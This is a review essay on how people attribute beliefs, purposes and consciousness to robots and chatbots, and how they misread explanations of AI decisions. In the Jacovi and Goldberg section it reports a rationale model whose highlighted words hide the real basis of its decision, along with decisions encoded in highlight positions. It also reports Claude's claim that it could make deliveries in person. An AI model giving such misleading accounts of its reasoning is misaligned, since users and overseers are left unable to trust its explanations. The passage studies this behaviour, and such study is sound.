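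Appearance also affected wording. People who saw the Toyota machine more often wrote that it had scanned something or used a sensor, where others wrote that it saw or noticed something. The more humanlike the robot, the less often people expected it to say that the user had told it to do the job. Kopecka and Such suggest that people may be reluctant to treat a humanlike robot as a tool, or may find it too eerie to want to talk to. The three groups were equally likely to expect the robot to refer to its programming. These results were exploratory, and the researchers tested many categories without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

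People rarely expected the robots to mention feelings or a choice between alternatives. Of 1,888 coded pieces of explanation, four referred to a feeling, such as being fed up with staying indoors, and two to a choice. The low count of choices can't test Miller's claim that explanations are contrastive, because Miller holds that the alternative usually goes unstated.

Kopecka and Such measured what people expect, which they point out may differ from what people prefer. Many participants also wrote in the third person ("It saw creases in the fabric"), so they may have been explaining the robot's behavior as observers instead of imagining how it would explain itself.

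### Purposes on the road, beliefs in the kitchen

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) had one group of people write explanations and another rate them, to find out which explanations people like. The 54 writers watched short overhead animations of a blue car in traffic. In one, the car slows before a right turn because a building blocks the view, then stops for pedestrians. The writers described what the car did, then answered separate prompts about why it took these actions over others to reach its goal, what influenced it, and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. The researchers told half of the writers that the car was self-driving.

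People often mentioned purposes even when asked only to describe the car's actions. Of 361 descriptions, 138 (38%) contained phrases such as "to let" or "in order to".

Another 382 people then rated the explanations for detail, completeness and how satisfying they were. Explanations got higher ratings the more they seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions, and this predicted the ratings better than mentions of other road users, the road layout or traffic laws. One of the best answers, rated 4.8 out of 5, was that the car acted to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe. "It just followed the directions" got 2.06. However, explanations written for the prompt about influences were rated as highly overall as those written for the prompt about goals. Many writers included both goals and influences in one answer, so the experiment does not show that people want purposes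 without causes.

Explanations of how things could have gone differently got slightly lower ratings. A typical one ("If there were no pedestrians, the car wouldn't have stopped") changes the cause and does not compare the car's action with an alternative, so the lower ratings may not be evidence against Miller. The prompt about goals did ask for such a comparison. Gyevnar and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people preferred "if" explanations for a simple program that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. A person told that she would have been under the limit after three drinks learns exactly what would have changed the result, while a change to a busy junction could have many effects.

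Gyevnar and colleagues found no difference in quality between explanations of the ordinary car and the self-driving one, and concluded that people have no qualms about attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to self-driving cars. This conclusion goes a little too far, because only the people who wrote the explanations were split into groups, and the questions to the raters called the car self-driving. The result shows that people explain a self-driving car about as well as an ordinary one, and with about as much reference to purpose, but not whether a listener would like the same explanation less if she thought it was about a machine.

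Wang and colleagues found what seems to be the opposite result about goals. They gave 33 students and university staff several kitchen scenarios like the one with the dishwasher, and asked them to rate how useful six explanations of the robot's unexpected action would be on a five-point scale. An explanation that gave only the robot's high-level goal scored 1.59, hardly better than one that just named an action (1.53). A long list of the robot's current intentions scored 3.34, and a long list of its beliefs scored 3.88. The best explanation gave only the key circumstances behind the decision and scored 4.38. Adding a superfluous action to that explanation lowered its score to 4.06.

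The two results are consistent because the listeners differed in what they already knew. The people who rated the driving explanations had not been told where the blue car was going, so they learned something new when they heard its goal. In the kitchen, the scenario had already described the robot's job. People learned nothing from hearing the high-level goal, and needed to know why the robot did the job that way. In Malle's terms, Wang and colleagues' "key circumstances" are belief reasons, because they are the beliefs the robot's plan depended on. The kitchen results therefore support de Graaf and Malle's proposal, but they also show that an explanation of the right kind can be useless if people already know what it says.

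People were also more likely to want an explanation when the robot had surprised them. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. If half the people at one level wanted an explanation, about 77% would want one at the next level up. Wang and colleagues used this finding to design a robot that keeps a list, for each action, of what a user would expect it to do next. When its next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and then adds it, so that it won't explain the same thing every day.

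The sample was only 33 people, all from universities, so the exact scores mean little, but the gap between 1.6 and 4.4 is too large to put down to chance. A more serious limitation is that both experiments measured opinions. People who find an explanation satisfying or useful may be no better at predicting what the robot will do, and Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether explanations that mention purposes improve those predictions.

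### Suggesting capacities the machine lacks

A robot that says "I saw the cup and wanted to put it away" may lead its user to think that it sees as she does and cares about tidiness. Gyevnar and colleagues found that people liked explanations in terms of purposes, but they warn that a sentence like "The car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" could make people anthropomorphise the car more, with effects that are hard to predict. After an accident, a company could also use such language to draw attention away from the people who designed the car. People may also attribute abilities to a robot that its designers did not give it. For example, Thellman and de Graaf found that some people thought a robot believed a human was deceiving it, although robots generally cannot reason about what others think.

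The kind of explanation people give for a robot's behavior seems to affect how much agency they attribute to it. *When robots appear to have a mind* (van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019) reports an experiment with Nao robots in which people attributed significantly more agency to a robot that seemed to fail from lack of effort than to one that seemed to fail from lack of ability. They also held the first robot somewhat more responsible. A robot that said it dropped a cup because it hadn't tried hard enough would presumably also lead people to overestimate its agency.

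But a robot can give reasons without claiming to have much of a mind. It can leave out mental verbs and just say that the door was closed. It also doesn't need to mention feelings, which people hardly ever expected from the robots in Kopecka and Such's experiment. They propose that robots could use less anthropomorphic explanations where people are likely to overestimate the robot. This would apply especially to a robot that looks like Nadine. "My camera did not detect a cup" is still a belief reason of a sort, and it reminds the user that a camera can miss things.

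Whether such an explanation is faithful depends on how the robot works. Wang and colleagues' robots run on a "belief-desire-intention" program, which stores a list of facts that the robot treats as true, a list of goals and a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a series of steps, and the robot adopts the plan when the trigger occurs and its stored facts satisfy the condition. Suppose the trigger is an order to load the cups and the condition is that the dishwasher is closed. When this robot says that it opened the dishwasher because it was closed, it is reporting the condition that the program checked. "Belief" here means an entry in a list, which is far less than a person's belief, but the entry did lead to the action. A robot whose behaviour comes from a trained network may have no such entry but could still produce the same sentence, and the user could not tell from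 the words alone whether they described what had happened inside the robot.

She could, however, check whether the dishwasher had been closed. The experiments on satisfaction did not measure this advantage of belief reasons. A user cannot verify a robot's claim that it wanted to be helpful, but if it says the door was closed and she can see that it had been open all along, she learns that something is wrong with the robot's information.

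## Whether people mean it, and whether they are wrong

A woman who says that her household robot "wants to help" may believe that it does, or she may only be using a handy phrase. Evidence about what she believes does little to settle whether the robot really has such a wish, and vice versa. *AI models as consciousness attributors* makes the same point about consciousness: the cues that lead people to think a system is conscious need not be the properties that would make it conscious.

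### Saying it and believing it

Researchers often write that people can "attribute" a belief to a robot without thinking it really has one. The philosopher Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, objects that hardly anyone has defined "attribute". Datteri proposes that a person attributes a mental state to a robot if and only if she believes the robot is in that state. People can say things they do not mean literally, but Datteri cannot see how anyone could believe non-literally that a robot wants something. By Datteri's definition, a driver who says her app "thinks" the road is closed may not be attributing a mental state to it. Most researchers use the word more broadly and count such talk as attribution, which is harmless as long as they do not treat it as proof that the speaker believes the app thinks.

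Datteri describes several views that could lie behind the same remark.

| View | What a person who says "the robot wants to help" thinks |
|---|---|
| Realism | The robot really wants to help. |
| Eliminativism | The robot has no wishes, and she does not mean the remark literally. |
| Reductionism | The robot is in some physical or computational state that makes the remark apt. |
| Fictionalism | The robot wants to help in a story or a game, much as Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street in the novels. |
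| Agnosticism | She has no opinion about whether the robot has wishes. |
| Instrumentalism | She assumes the wish in order to predict the robot, whatever she believes. |

A person can hold some of these views at the same time. Datteri thinks that Heider and Simmel's viewers were probably fictionalists, who took the triangle to be angry in the story, and that they could also have been sure that cardboard has no feelings. Instrumentalism differs from the other views because it is a decision rather than a belief, like accepting a premise for the sake of argument.

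Thellman and Ziemke, whom Datteri quotes, knew of no evidence that these views affect anyone's ability to predict behaviour. This agrees with Dennett's view of the chess player. Datteri expects them to affect other things, above all how humanlike the robot's mind seems, and probably how people judge its actions morally. Someone who believes that people have minds and robots don't will not find the robot's mind humanlike, however freely she talks about its wishes. This is an argument from definitions, and Datteri offers no data for it.

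Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, similarly distinguishes "ironic" from "unironic" attribution, and counts an attribution as unironic if the speaker would stand by it on reflection. One sign that people mean what they say is that they are willing to take risks for it. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious and tried to get it a lawyer. Google later dismissed him, and it is hard to see what he did as play. But Shevlin suspects that many people who use companion chatbots are at least half playing, or do not know how seriously they mean what they say.

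### How researchers measure attribution

Most researchers ask people to rate a thing's mental capacities or to choose between descriptions of what it did. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) examines the most developed questionnaire of this kind, the InStance test. It has 34 scenes, each with three photographs of a humanoid robot called iCub. In one scene, iCub leans towards its opponent's cards while the opponent looks away. Participants move a slider between "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at his opponent's cards" and "iCub was unbalanced for a moment", and the average slider position gives a score from 0 to 100.

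Someone could score high because they believe that iCub cheats or because they find that a good way to describe the picture, and the test does not distinguish between the two. Some of the supposedly mechanical answers also involve mental states. For example, one answer says that iCub "tracked the girl's hand movements", and Datteri argues that a robot needs an internal representation of something to track it, which is close to having a belief about it.

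Datteri also points out that the test doesn't measure whether people expect the robot to act sensibly. Suppose two people watch a robot vacuum cleaner with a low battery. Both think it wants to recharge and believes its docking station is in the kitchen. One expects it to do whatever is most sensible, as Dennett's intentional stance requires, while the other expects it to follow a fixed rule of turning towards the room with the docking station. Both correctly predict that it will turn towards the kitchen. If somebody shuts the kitchen door, the first may expect it to look for another way in, and the second may expect it to keep bumping into the door. The test would give both the same score for attributing mental states, although they have different ideas about how the machine works.

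Free descriptions, such as the stories that Heider and Simmel collected, show what people say unprompted, but researchers then have to decide which words count as attributing a mind. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) built a coding scheme for chat messages in which a user attributes a mind to the assistant if, for instance, she asks "What do you think?" or tells it a secret. Two trained coders agreed closely on a small sample. But people may ask a chatbot what it thinks just as a way of asking for advice. When Yan and colleagues left out such requests, the effects of the two user characteristics that had raised attribution most fell by about half. The "users" in these conversations were language models playing people, so the figures don't show how often real users attribute minds to chatbots.

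Behaviour can reveal reactions that people would not report. People tend to look where another face is looking. In experiments that Datteri reviews, they did this more with a robot's face when told that a human was controlling it, but the researchers did not check what participants came to believe about the robot. Fast reactions do not prove belief either. Datteri cites Fussell and colleagues' observation that people can judge a metaphor such as "my surgeon is a butcher" as quickly as a literal statement.

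### More than one kind of mind

People credit the same thing with some mental capacities but not others, and a single score for "having a mind" hides this. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked more than 2,000 people to compare characters such as a baby, a dog, God and a robot on 18 mental capacities. The answers varied mainly along two dimensions, which Freire and colleagues describe as agency (including planning, self-control and communication) and experience (including pain, pleasure, hunger and consciousness). People gave the robot some agency but very little experience.

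In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (2017), Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman asked each participant to rate one thing, such as a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities. The capacities whose ratings rose and fell together formed three groups. "Body" contained sensations such as hunger and pain, "heart" contained the ability to tell right from wrong and emotions such as pride, and "mind" contained abilities such as seeing and remembering.

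The two results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Gray and colleagues asked which of two characters had more of a capacity, so their dimensions describe how characters differ. Weisman and colleagues asked which capacities people think belong together in the same thing. Either way, people may say that a chatbot remembers and plans without thinking that it can suffer, and researchers who ask only about consciousness will miss most of what these people attribute to it.

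### What people attribute to language models

Published figures for how many people think chatbots are conscious vary widely, largely because surveys ask different questions. Shevlin describes a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming, who asked people how likely it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. About two-thirds gave an answer above zero, but that includes people who thought the chance was very small, so it doesn't show that two-thirds believed ChatGPT was conscious. In a later Global Dialogues survey of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries, about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. That could mean a settled conviction or a belief that lasted only a few minutes.

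Two sets of experiments show the same spread. Most people studied by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues rated a chatbot as conscious, while most of those studied by Kirk and colleagues did not think that AI really was conscious. Chen and colleagues asked for sincere views more plainly than many surveys do, by telling participants to rate their "beliefs about current large language models". They found that the video presenting the models as companions changed which mental capacities people attributed to them.

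In a 2026 study with 1,092 participants, Louis Longin, Ophelia Deroy and colleagues compared how people judge AI and humans. According to idw's German press release *Wie Menschen das Bewusstsein von Künstlicher Intelligenz beurteilen* (2026), one group read short scenarios in which an AI reacted more or less strongly to its surroundings, such as noises or other people's emotions, and another group read the same scenarios about a human. Both the AI and the human seemed more conscious and aware the more they reacted. Ratings of awareness followed much the same pattern for both, but even the most responsive AI seemed less conscious than the least responsive human.

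People therefore seem to use "aware" for what a thing does and "conscious" for something they doubt a machine has. This resembles Gray and colleagues' division between agency and experience. Deroy suggests that people may use mental words for AI only because they have no better ones, which would make much of this talk reductionist in Datteri's sense. However, the participants only read about an AI, and talking to one may be more persuasive.

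What a language model says also affects how conscious it seems. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which a model's emotional expressions and reflections on its own thinking made it seem conscious more than its apparent knowledge did. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of such a reflection. The same cue made some people more likely to see consciousness and others less likely, so an average can hide opposite reactions.

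### Whether the impression survives knowing better

People may also respond to a chatbot as if someone were there while sincerely denying that anyone is. Macrine (2026) proposes in *The Embodied Hijack* that this is the normal case. For nearly all of human history, fluent and responsive conversation came only from bodies that had to keep themselves alive. On Macrine's account, the brain therefore expects a living agent behind any such conversation, and learning that a language model is not one does little to change this expectation.

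This hypothesis goes further than the claim that people attribute minds too readily. It predicts that the response will persist even when people are told the system has no inner life, grow as systems become more fluent, and vary independently of what people say they believe. The hypothesis concerns sustained conversation with a language model, so Heyselaar's finding that participants were not polite to a desktop computer does not count against it.

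Macrine proposes an experiment with one language model and two interfaces. One shows only text, while the other adds a synthetic voice and speaks in the first person. The researchers tell everyone that both systems are language models without consciousness or understanding, and participants confirm this. During the conversation, the researchers measure how quickly people correct or excuse an error, whether their language suggests they feel they have company, how willingly they disclose personal information and whether they follow advice. Afterwards, they ask whether the system has a mind. If Macrine is right, both groups will answer that question in about the same way, but the group with the voice will treat the system more like a person. If people's behaviour follows their stated beliefs, or does not differ between the interfaces, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

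Nobody has yet reported the results of this experiment, and the evidence Macrine cites is weaker than Macrine suggests. For example, Colombatto and Fleming found that more frequent users of ChatGPT attribute more consciousness to it. But those participants were stating what they thought, and users who say that ChatGPT may well be conscious are not people who know it has no mind but respond as if it had one.

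In a month-long study by Kirk and colleagues, however, warmer chatbots slightly strengthened users' belief that AI really is conscious. This is not a direct test, because the researchers had not first told users that AI isn't conscious. Still, it suggests that repeated impressions may gradually change people's beliefs, in which case impressions and beliefs would not stay separate for long.

Macrine's measures could also reflect behavior that requires no impression of a mind. People might excuse a talking system's mistakes out of the mindless habit that Nass and Moon described, or confide in it as they would in a diary. They might also respond more slowly to a voice because listening takes longer than reading. A better test would vary people's beliefs as well as the interface. Researchers could thoroughly demonstrate to half of the participants how the model produces text, check that this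 had changed their minds, and then see whether they also behaved differently in conversation. Macrine accepts that the hypothesis would be undermined if such lessons led people to attribute fewer mental states to the model while talking to it.

### The case for machine beliefs

Whether people are wrong to attribute beliefs to machines depends on what a belief is. Several leading accounts of belief do not require a brain or feelings.

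*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies these accounts to "language agents", programs that combine a language model with a memory and a way of making plans. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town that researchers built in 2023. For each resident, the program keeps a file of memories, which records what the resident observes in ordinary sentences. The language model scores these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and uses the relevant ones to write a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One resident, whose description included the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party, invited every other resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the plan.

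On a dispositional account, beliefs and desires are tendencies to act. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defines the two together. On his account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. The party planner seems to meet this definition, because she sends invitations, which would lead to a party if the sentences in her memory were true.

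A functionalist defines a mental state by its role in the whole system, such as what causes it and what it causes. The agent does well by this standard too, since its observations add sentences to its memory, and those sentences shape its plans. For Dennett, any system that people can predict well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires really is a believer. It would be hard to explain how the planner's many conversations were related without referring to the goal of a party.

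Some more demanding accounts tie belief or desire to conscious experience. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to have conscious experiences in what it takes to believe something, so an agent with all the right behaviour but no experiences would be a borderline case. Others hold that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it, which would rule out desires in anything that cannot feel. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if intelligent aliens landed, we could know that they had beliefs before we had any idea whether they were conscious. This reply is persuasive about belief but less so about desire, because someone who doubts that the aliens feel anything may also doubt that they really want anything.

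### The case against

Critics of machine belief often say that a language model only predicts the next word, and Shevlin thinks the same reasoning would rule out human beliefs too. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between what a system computes, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A description at one of these levels does not make descriptions at the others false. For example, a complete description of a person's nerve cells would not make it false that she believes it will rain.

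Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues raised a more specific objection in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They argued that a language model's text does not come from any intention to communicate. When a friend says that the soup is hot, she wants her listener to know it and has some idea of what the listener already knows. In their view, a model has no such aim and no picture of the world or the reader. It combines forms of words from its training data, and readers supply the meaning. If they are right, a model can write a correct sentence about hot soup without understanding it.

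The objection is strongest against a model that has learned only from text and only continues it. Shevlin points out that current systems also interpret images, search the web and cooperate with other systems, apparently in pursuit of stable goals. Such a system can check whether its text is true and change what it does next. This makes it harder to describe everything the system does as rearranging words, though it doesn't prove that the system understands.

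A model's statements about itself are poor evidence. People often write about their thoughts and feelings, so a model trained on their writing will do the same whether or not it has any. Shevlin recalls that in 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending business. Claude wrote that it would deliver goods in person, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie", which it could not do because it has no body.

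A compromise is to treat the model as playing a role. Users can then predict a chatbot by asking what a helpful assistant would say, just as they follow a character in a play, without believing that the assistant exists. Shevlin objects that an actor playing an angry man really intends to look angry, and that this intention explains the performance. If nobody is playing the chatbot's role, its consistency needs some other explanation. The people who wrote the training text could be part of that explanation, but they did not foresee the particular tasks that a system carries out today.

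Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor set a higher standard. Fodor held that a belief is a relation to an internal representation that has its own structure and helps to cause behaviour. On this view, a system could behave exactly as if it had beliefs without having any. Whether language models meet this standard depends on what happens inside them, so conversation with them cannot settle the question.

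Shevlin suggests that some mental concepts are "shallow" and others "deep". People apply a shallow concept based on stable patterns of behaviour, as when they conclude that a colleague who keeps buying lottery tickets wants to win. A deep concept such as nausea is tied to particular bodily processes. Belief and desire look fairly shallow, so a machine could have something like them without having anything like pain. Shevlin also thinks that belief may come in degrees. Patients with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, yet they don't work out who did it or why, which makes their conviction less like an ordinary belief.

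### Dawkins and Claude

In May 2026, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins published an article suggesting that Claude may be conscious. According to ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026), a reply by Julian Koplin and Megan Frances Moss, Dawkins did not claim to be certain but found Claude's abilities hard to explain without some kind of inner experience. He also wrote of hiding any doubts about Claude's consciousness from it "for fear of hurting her feelings". That sentence ends with an exclamation mark, so he may have been joking, sincerely worried or both.

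Koplin and Moss reply that few people would think a language model was conscious if they used it before programmers had steered it to act as a helpful assistant. At that stage, it might continue a question as if it were dialogue in a crime novel, and describe the speaker's murder. Programmers could have steered it to act as a squirrel instead, which chatbots also do well.

The squirrel example is a good reason to distrust what Claude says about its feelings, but it doesn't answer Dawkins's argument from ability, because a model that can solve a hard problem as an assistant might also solve it while playing a squirrel. Koplin and Moss write that the role affects only the shallowest layers of the technology and leaves the model unchanged. This is not generally true, since developers usually create the assistant partly by further training, which changes the model. If people's impressions of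 a polished chatbot are unreliable, their impressions of a raw model are unreliable too.

Dawkins's argument is weakest where it moves from ability to experience. Claude's abilities may be good evidence that it has something like beliefs, at least on the accounts of Stalnaker and Dennett, neither of which mentions experience. Koplin and Moss note that behaviour is also the strongest argument for consciousness in animals. But dogs do not learn to yelp from human writing about pain. A language model's training on human writing is a rival explanation for everything it writes about its inner life.

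Belief, intention and consciousness therefore need separate evidence. For belief, the evidence could be that information the system has received affects what it does across many tasks. Intention also requires something like a plan that guides later actions. The party planner in Smallville had such a plan, but a chatbot that answers a single question may not. Consciousness is the hardest to establish, and showing that a system lacks it would not show that the system has no beliefs. Shevlin concludes from this that it may be acceptable for a chatbot to speak of its beliefs, but not to claim emotions or bodily sensations that it probably lacks.

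Even a well-founded attribution of belief can mislead people about how a system works. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is allergic to nuts. She assumes that it now believes this and predicts that it will leave almonds out of a cake recipe, and she may be right every time she asks that afternoon. But Shevlin notes that many of the beliefs a language model picks up from a user last only for one conversation, or belong to one user's account. If she asks for another recipe in a new conversation next month, it may well contain almonds, although a friend she had told would still know about the allergy.

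## How explanations of machine decisions are misread

When the woman with the nut allergy doesn't know something about the chatbot, she assumes what would be true of a friend. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people read explanations of machine decisions in much the same way.

On this account, a reader turns an explanation into a story about how the decision came about. If the story includes something that seems able to represent the world, such as a program, she treats it as an actor and works out what it had in mind, partly by imagining herself in its place. She may also fill in parts of the story that the explanation leaves out, perhaps without noticing. The proposal draws on earlier psychology, including Heider and Simmel's film and Malle's categories of explanation. Jacovi and colleagues did not test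 it on readers, so their claims about how people will misread particular explanations are predictions.

### A car drives into a wall

Their main example is a self-driving car that crashed. The speed limit was 20 km/h, but there was debris on the car's camera, and the software misread the sign as 50. The car was doing 50 when it hit a bump it could not have detected. It left the road, could no longer steer and ran into a wall.

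The internal representation is how the actor takes the world to be, correctly or not. Here, the software represents the sign as a 50 km/h sign and has a rule to drive no faster than the limit. Representation causes are the things in the world that produced this representation. In this case, they are the sign, the camera and the debris. If one of them had been different, the software might have represented the limit differently.

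External causes affect the outcome without affecting what the actor represents. The bump is an external cause because without it the car would still have misread the sign and driven at 50, but it would not have crashed. Similarly, a faulty alarm may help a man rob a bank without being the reason he wanted the money.

As in Miller's account, the contrast case is what the listener compares the event with. It can be imaginary, as when someone says that a car with a clean camera would have read the sign correctly. It can also be real, as when someone points out that the same car took the same road last week at 20 km/h, with nothing on its camera, and arrived safely.

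Suppose the manufacturer says only that the car thought the limit was 50. A listener may guess that the car's map was out of date and expect it to speed along this road every day. If she hears only about the debris, she may conclude that the car crashed because it could not detect the wall. If nobody mentions the bump, she will probably think that driving at 50 was enough to cause the crash.

Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if it gives the reader a coherent mental model, meaning a picture of how the system works that its later behaviour does not contradict. Someone who thinks that a ball still exists under a cup has a coherent model, because the ball is there when she lifts the cup. The listener who blamed the map lacks one, because the next day the car drives down the same road at 20 km/h with a clean camera, and she has to revise her model.

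She can then revise her model, ask another question and watch what the car does next. Jacovi and colleagues regard this whole exchange as the explanation, so a contradiction along the way doesn't mean the explanation has failed. They leave it to society or regulators to decide how much checking is enough.

### What common methods leave out

Jacovi and colleagues examined several common types of explanation for AI systems and found that each left something out. The table covers four types. Its last column illustrates what a reader might assume and does not report experimental findings.

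| Explanation | What it shows | What it leaves out | What a reader may supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | Which words mattered | What the program took them to mean, and which other words would have changed the result | It marked what it thought was important |
| Feature weights | How much each part of the input mattered | How the program interpreted that part | It cares about this, or is prejudiced about it |
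| Concept scores | Whether a concept such as "whiskers" played a part | What in the picture produced the concept | It noticed the whiskers |
| Generated sentences | A reason in words | What led to that reason, and what would have changed it | It knows why it decided, and wants to tell me |

Methods such as LIME produce feature weights by changing parts of the input and recording how the output changes. Highlighting often works the same way but marks the words that mattered most instead of giving numbers. Suppose a program classifies the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and highlights "Mexican". A person who marked that word might love Mexican food. But the reader can't tell whether the program groups "Mexican" with national cuisines, like "Indian", or with kinds of food, like "fish", so she doesn't know which replacement words would change the result.

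Some wrong guesses are more serious. If a program that screens job applications gives a high weight to the word "she", a reader may well conclude that it is prejudiced against women. It may be, but the word could get the same weight because the program uses it to keep track of which person a sentence is about.

Researchers produce concept scores by collecting pictures that contain something, such as whiskers, finding the pattern of activity that these pictures cause inside the program, and testing whether that pattern affects a decision. If a program classifies a cat as a carnivore and "whiskers" gets a high score, readers will naturally assume that the program detected the cat's whiskers. But long blades of grass in the background may have caused the pattern, in which case pictures of other animals in long grass will cause it too. Some simpler methods show only that the pattern is present,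 so it may not have affected the decision.

A program that explains itself in sentences has usually learned to do so from explanations people wrote. It might write that the cat is a carnivore "because it has whiskers". Jacovi and colleagues think this kind of explanation has the same gaps as a concept score, although the two methods work very differently.

Other methods present an example from the training data that influenced the decision. If a program classifies a cat as a carnivore and presents a picture of a tiger, the reader will look for something the two animals share, such as stripes. If it then wrongly classifies a lion as a non-carnivore and presents the same picture, she will supply a different contrast and look for a way the lion and the tiger differ.

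### Why did it highlight that?

Highlighting is especially easy to misread because people do it for many reasons. A student may mark a definition, a sentence she expects to forget or a claim she disagrees with. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines what readers might assume when a program highlights part of a text it has classified.

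A reader may take the marked words as a summary and think that the program first picked out the important parts of the text and then based its decision on them. Or she may take them as evidence and think that the program decided first and then looked for words that supported its decision. The difference matters if she wants to dispute the result. If the marked words are a summary, the program used nothing else, and she can object that it ignored something important. If they are evidence, it may have used the rest of the text too.

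A person reading an explanation may also take it as an argument meant to convince her. Jacovi and Goldberg see an ethical problem in designing explanations to convince people, because she wants to understand the decision, and the program may be wrong.

In many of these programs, a selector chooses some words and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers have generally called such highlights faithful, since nothing else reached the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this is not enough. They imagine a review of a film about the history of Iran, whose writer found the film interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. The program has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. Its selector has also learned to imitate the highlights people make, and people would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. So the selector classifies the review as negative because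 of "Iran" but passes on only "disappointed", and the predictor then classifies the review as negative too. The highlight correctly shows what reached the predictor, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have made the result positive.

The selector's training rewarded it both for highlighting as people do and for getting the result right. Those two rewards are enough to produce the misleading mark without any wish to deceive. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore attribute a human motive to such a program when they write that it has an incentive to lie and "pretend it had made an innocent mistake".

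A selector could also pass on its decision through the position of the marks, for example by highlighting the beginning of a text for one result and the end for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg tested this by training another program to guess the decisions of existing systems from the positions alone. For film reviews, where random guesses would be right 50% of the time, the program was right 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another. A reader who assumes that only the words matter could therefore be wrong, although this doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions.

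Highlighted words can also be poor summaries of a text. On film reviews, three systems that based their decisions on highlighted words made 13% to 22% more errors than comparable systems that used the whole text.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the program to make true an assumption that readers make. The program first decides from the full text, then looks for words that would lead to the same decision on their own, and checks that they do. The marked words are then certain to be evidence for the decision. But this might not expose the problem with "Iran", because "disappointed" might also lead to a negative result on its own. The reader would know that the word supports the decision, but not what made the difference. Designers could also try to correct readers' assumptions by making clear what the marks mean, as Jacovi and colleagues mention.

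### Numbers without labels

People also judge how clever a machine is by the form of its explanations. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people in the United States videos of three robots that had to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. Of these people, 96 were students in a university AI course, and 83 had no knowledge of AI or programming.

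The robots ran the same program and made the same moves, including when they failed. They differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons in everyday language, one announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed unlabeled numbers, which were the program's estimates of how much reward each possible move would eventually bring. Viewers ranked the robots on five qualities, such as how intelligent and how understandable they were, and explained each ranking.

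The robot that gave reasons came first overall. Both groups found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements. The AI students still ranked the robot that gave numbers as more intelligent than the one that made announcements, while the other group did not consider any robot significantly more intelligent than the others. Since the robots behaved identically, any impression of greater intelligence could only have come from the commentary.

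One student thought the robot with the numbers was "trying very hard" because it gave mathematical evidence for its moves. Others expected the numbers to help them repair the robot if it failed, although the numbers cannot show why the program rated one move above another. A viewer with no AI background judged the robot intelligent because its output was impossible to understand. Some people without an AI background even thought the bare announcements showed that the robot knew what it was doing. A person who writes out calculations has usually thought about the problem, and one who speaks briefly may well be confident, but neither inference holds for these robots.

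Ehsan and colleagues could not randomly assign people an AI background, so something else about the two groups may explain why they differed. The robot that gave reasons also made jokes, which viewers enjoyed, so its success may not be due to the reasons alone. Participants also didn't have to predict what a robot would do next. The experiment shows that people read a lot into unlabelled numbers, but it doesn't show how often this would lead them to a bad decision.

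### Why 38-year-olds earn more

Training in AI doesn't prevent people from misreading explanations designed for professionals. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a program trained on 1994 American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant had charts from one of two widely used tools, either SHAP or a tool that displays a simpler kind of model. That model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so a chart can show each contribution directly.

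The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, as analysts sometimes do when an age is missing. As a result, the program's predictions jumped at 38. Only four of the 11 participants showed any suspicion of this. One said that 38 seemed to have the highest positive influence on income and, though not sure why, decided that it "makes sense". Only one participant noticed that federal employees appeared in the data under three different names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

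Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. They gave 97 of them charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident than the others that the program was reasonable, so they did not accept whatever a chart showed. But they were about as willing to put the program into use, and no more likely to say they were suspicious of the data or the tools.

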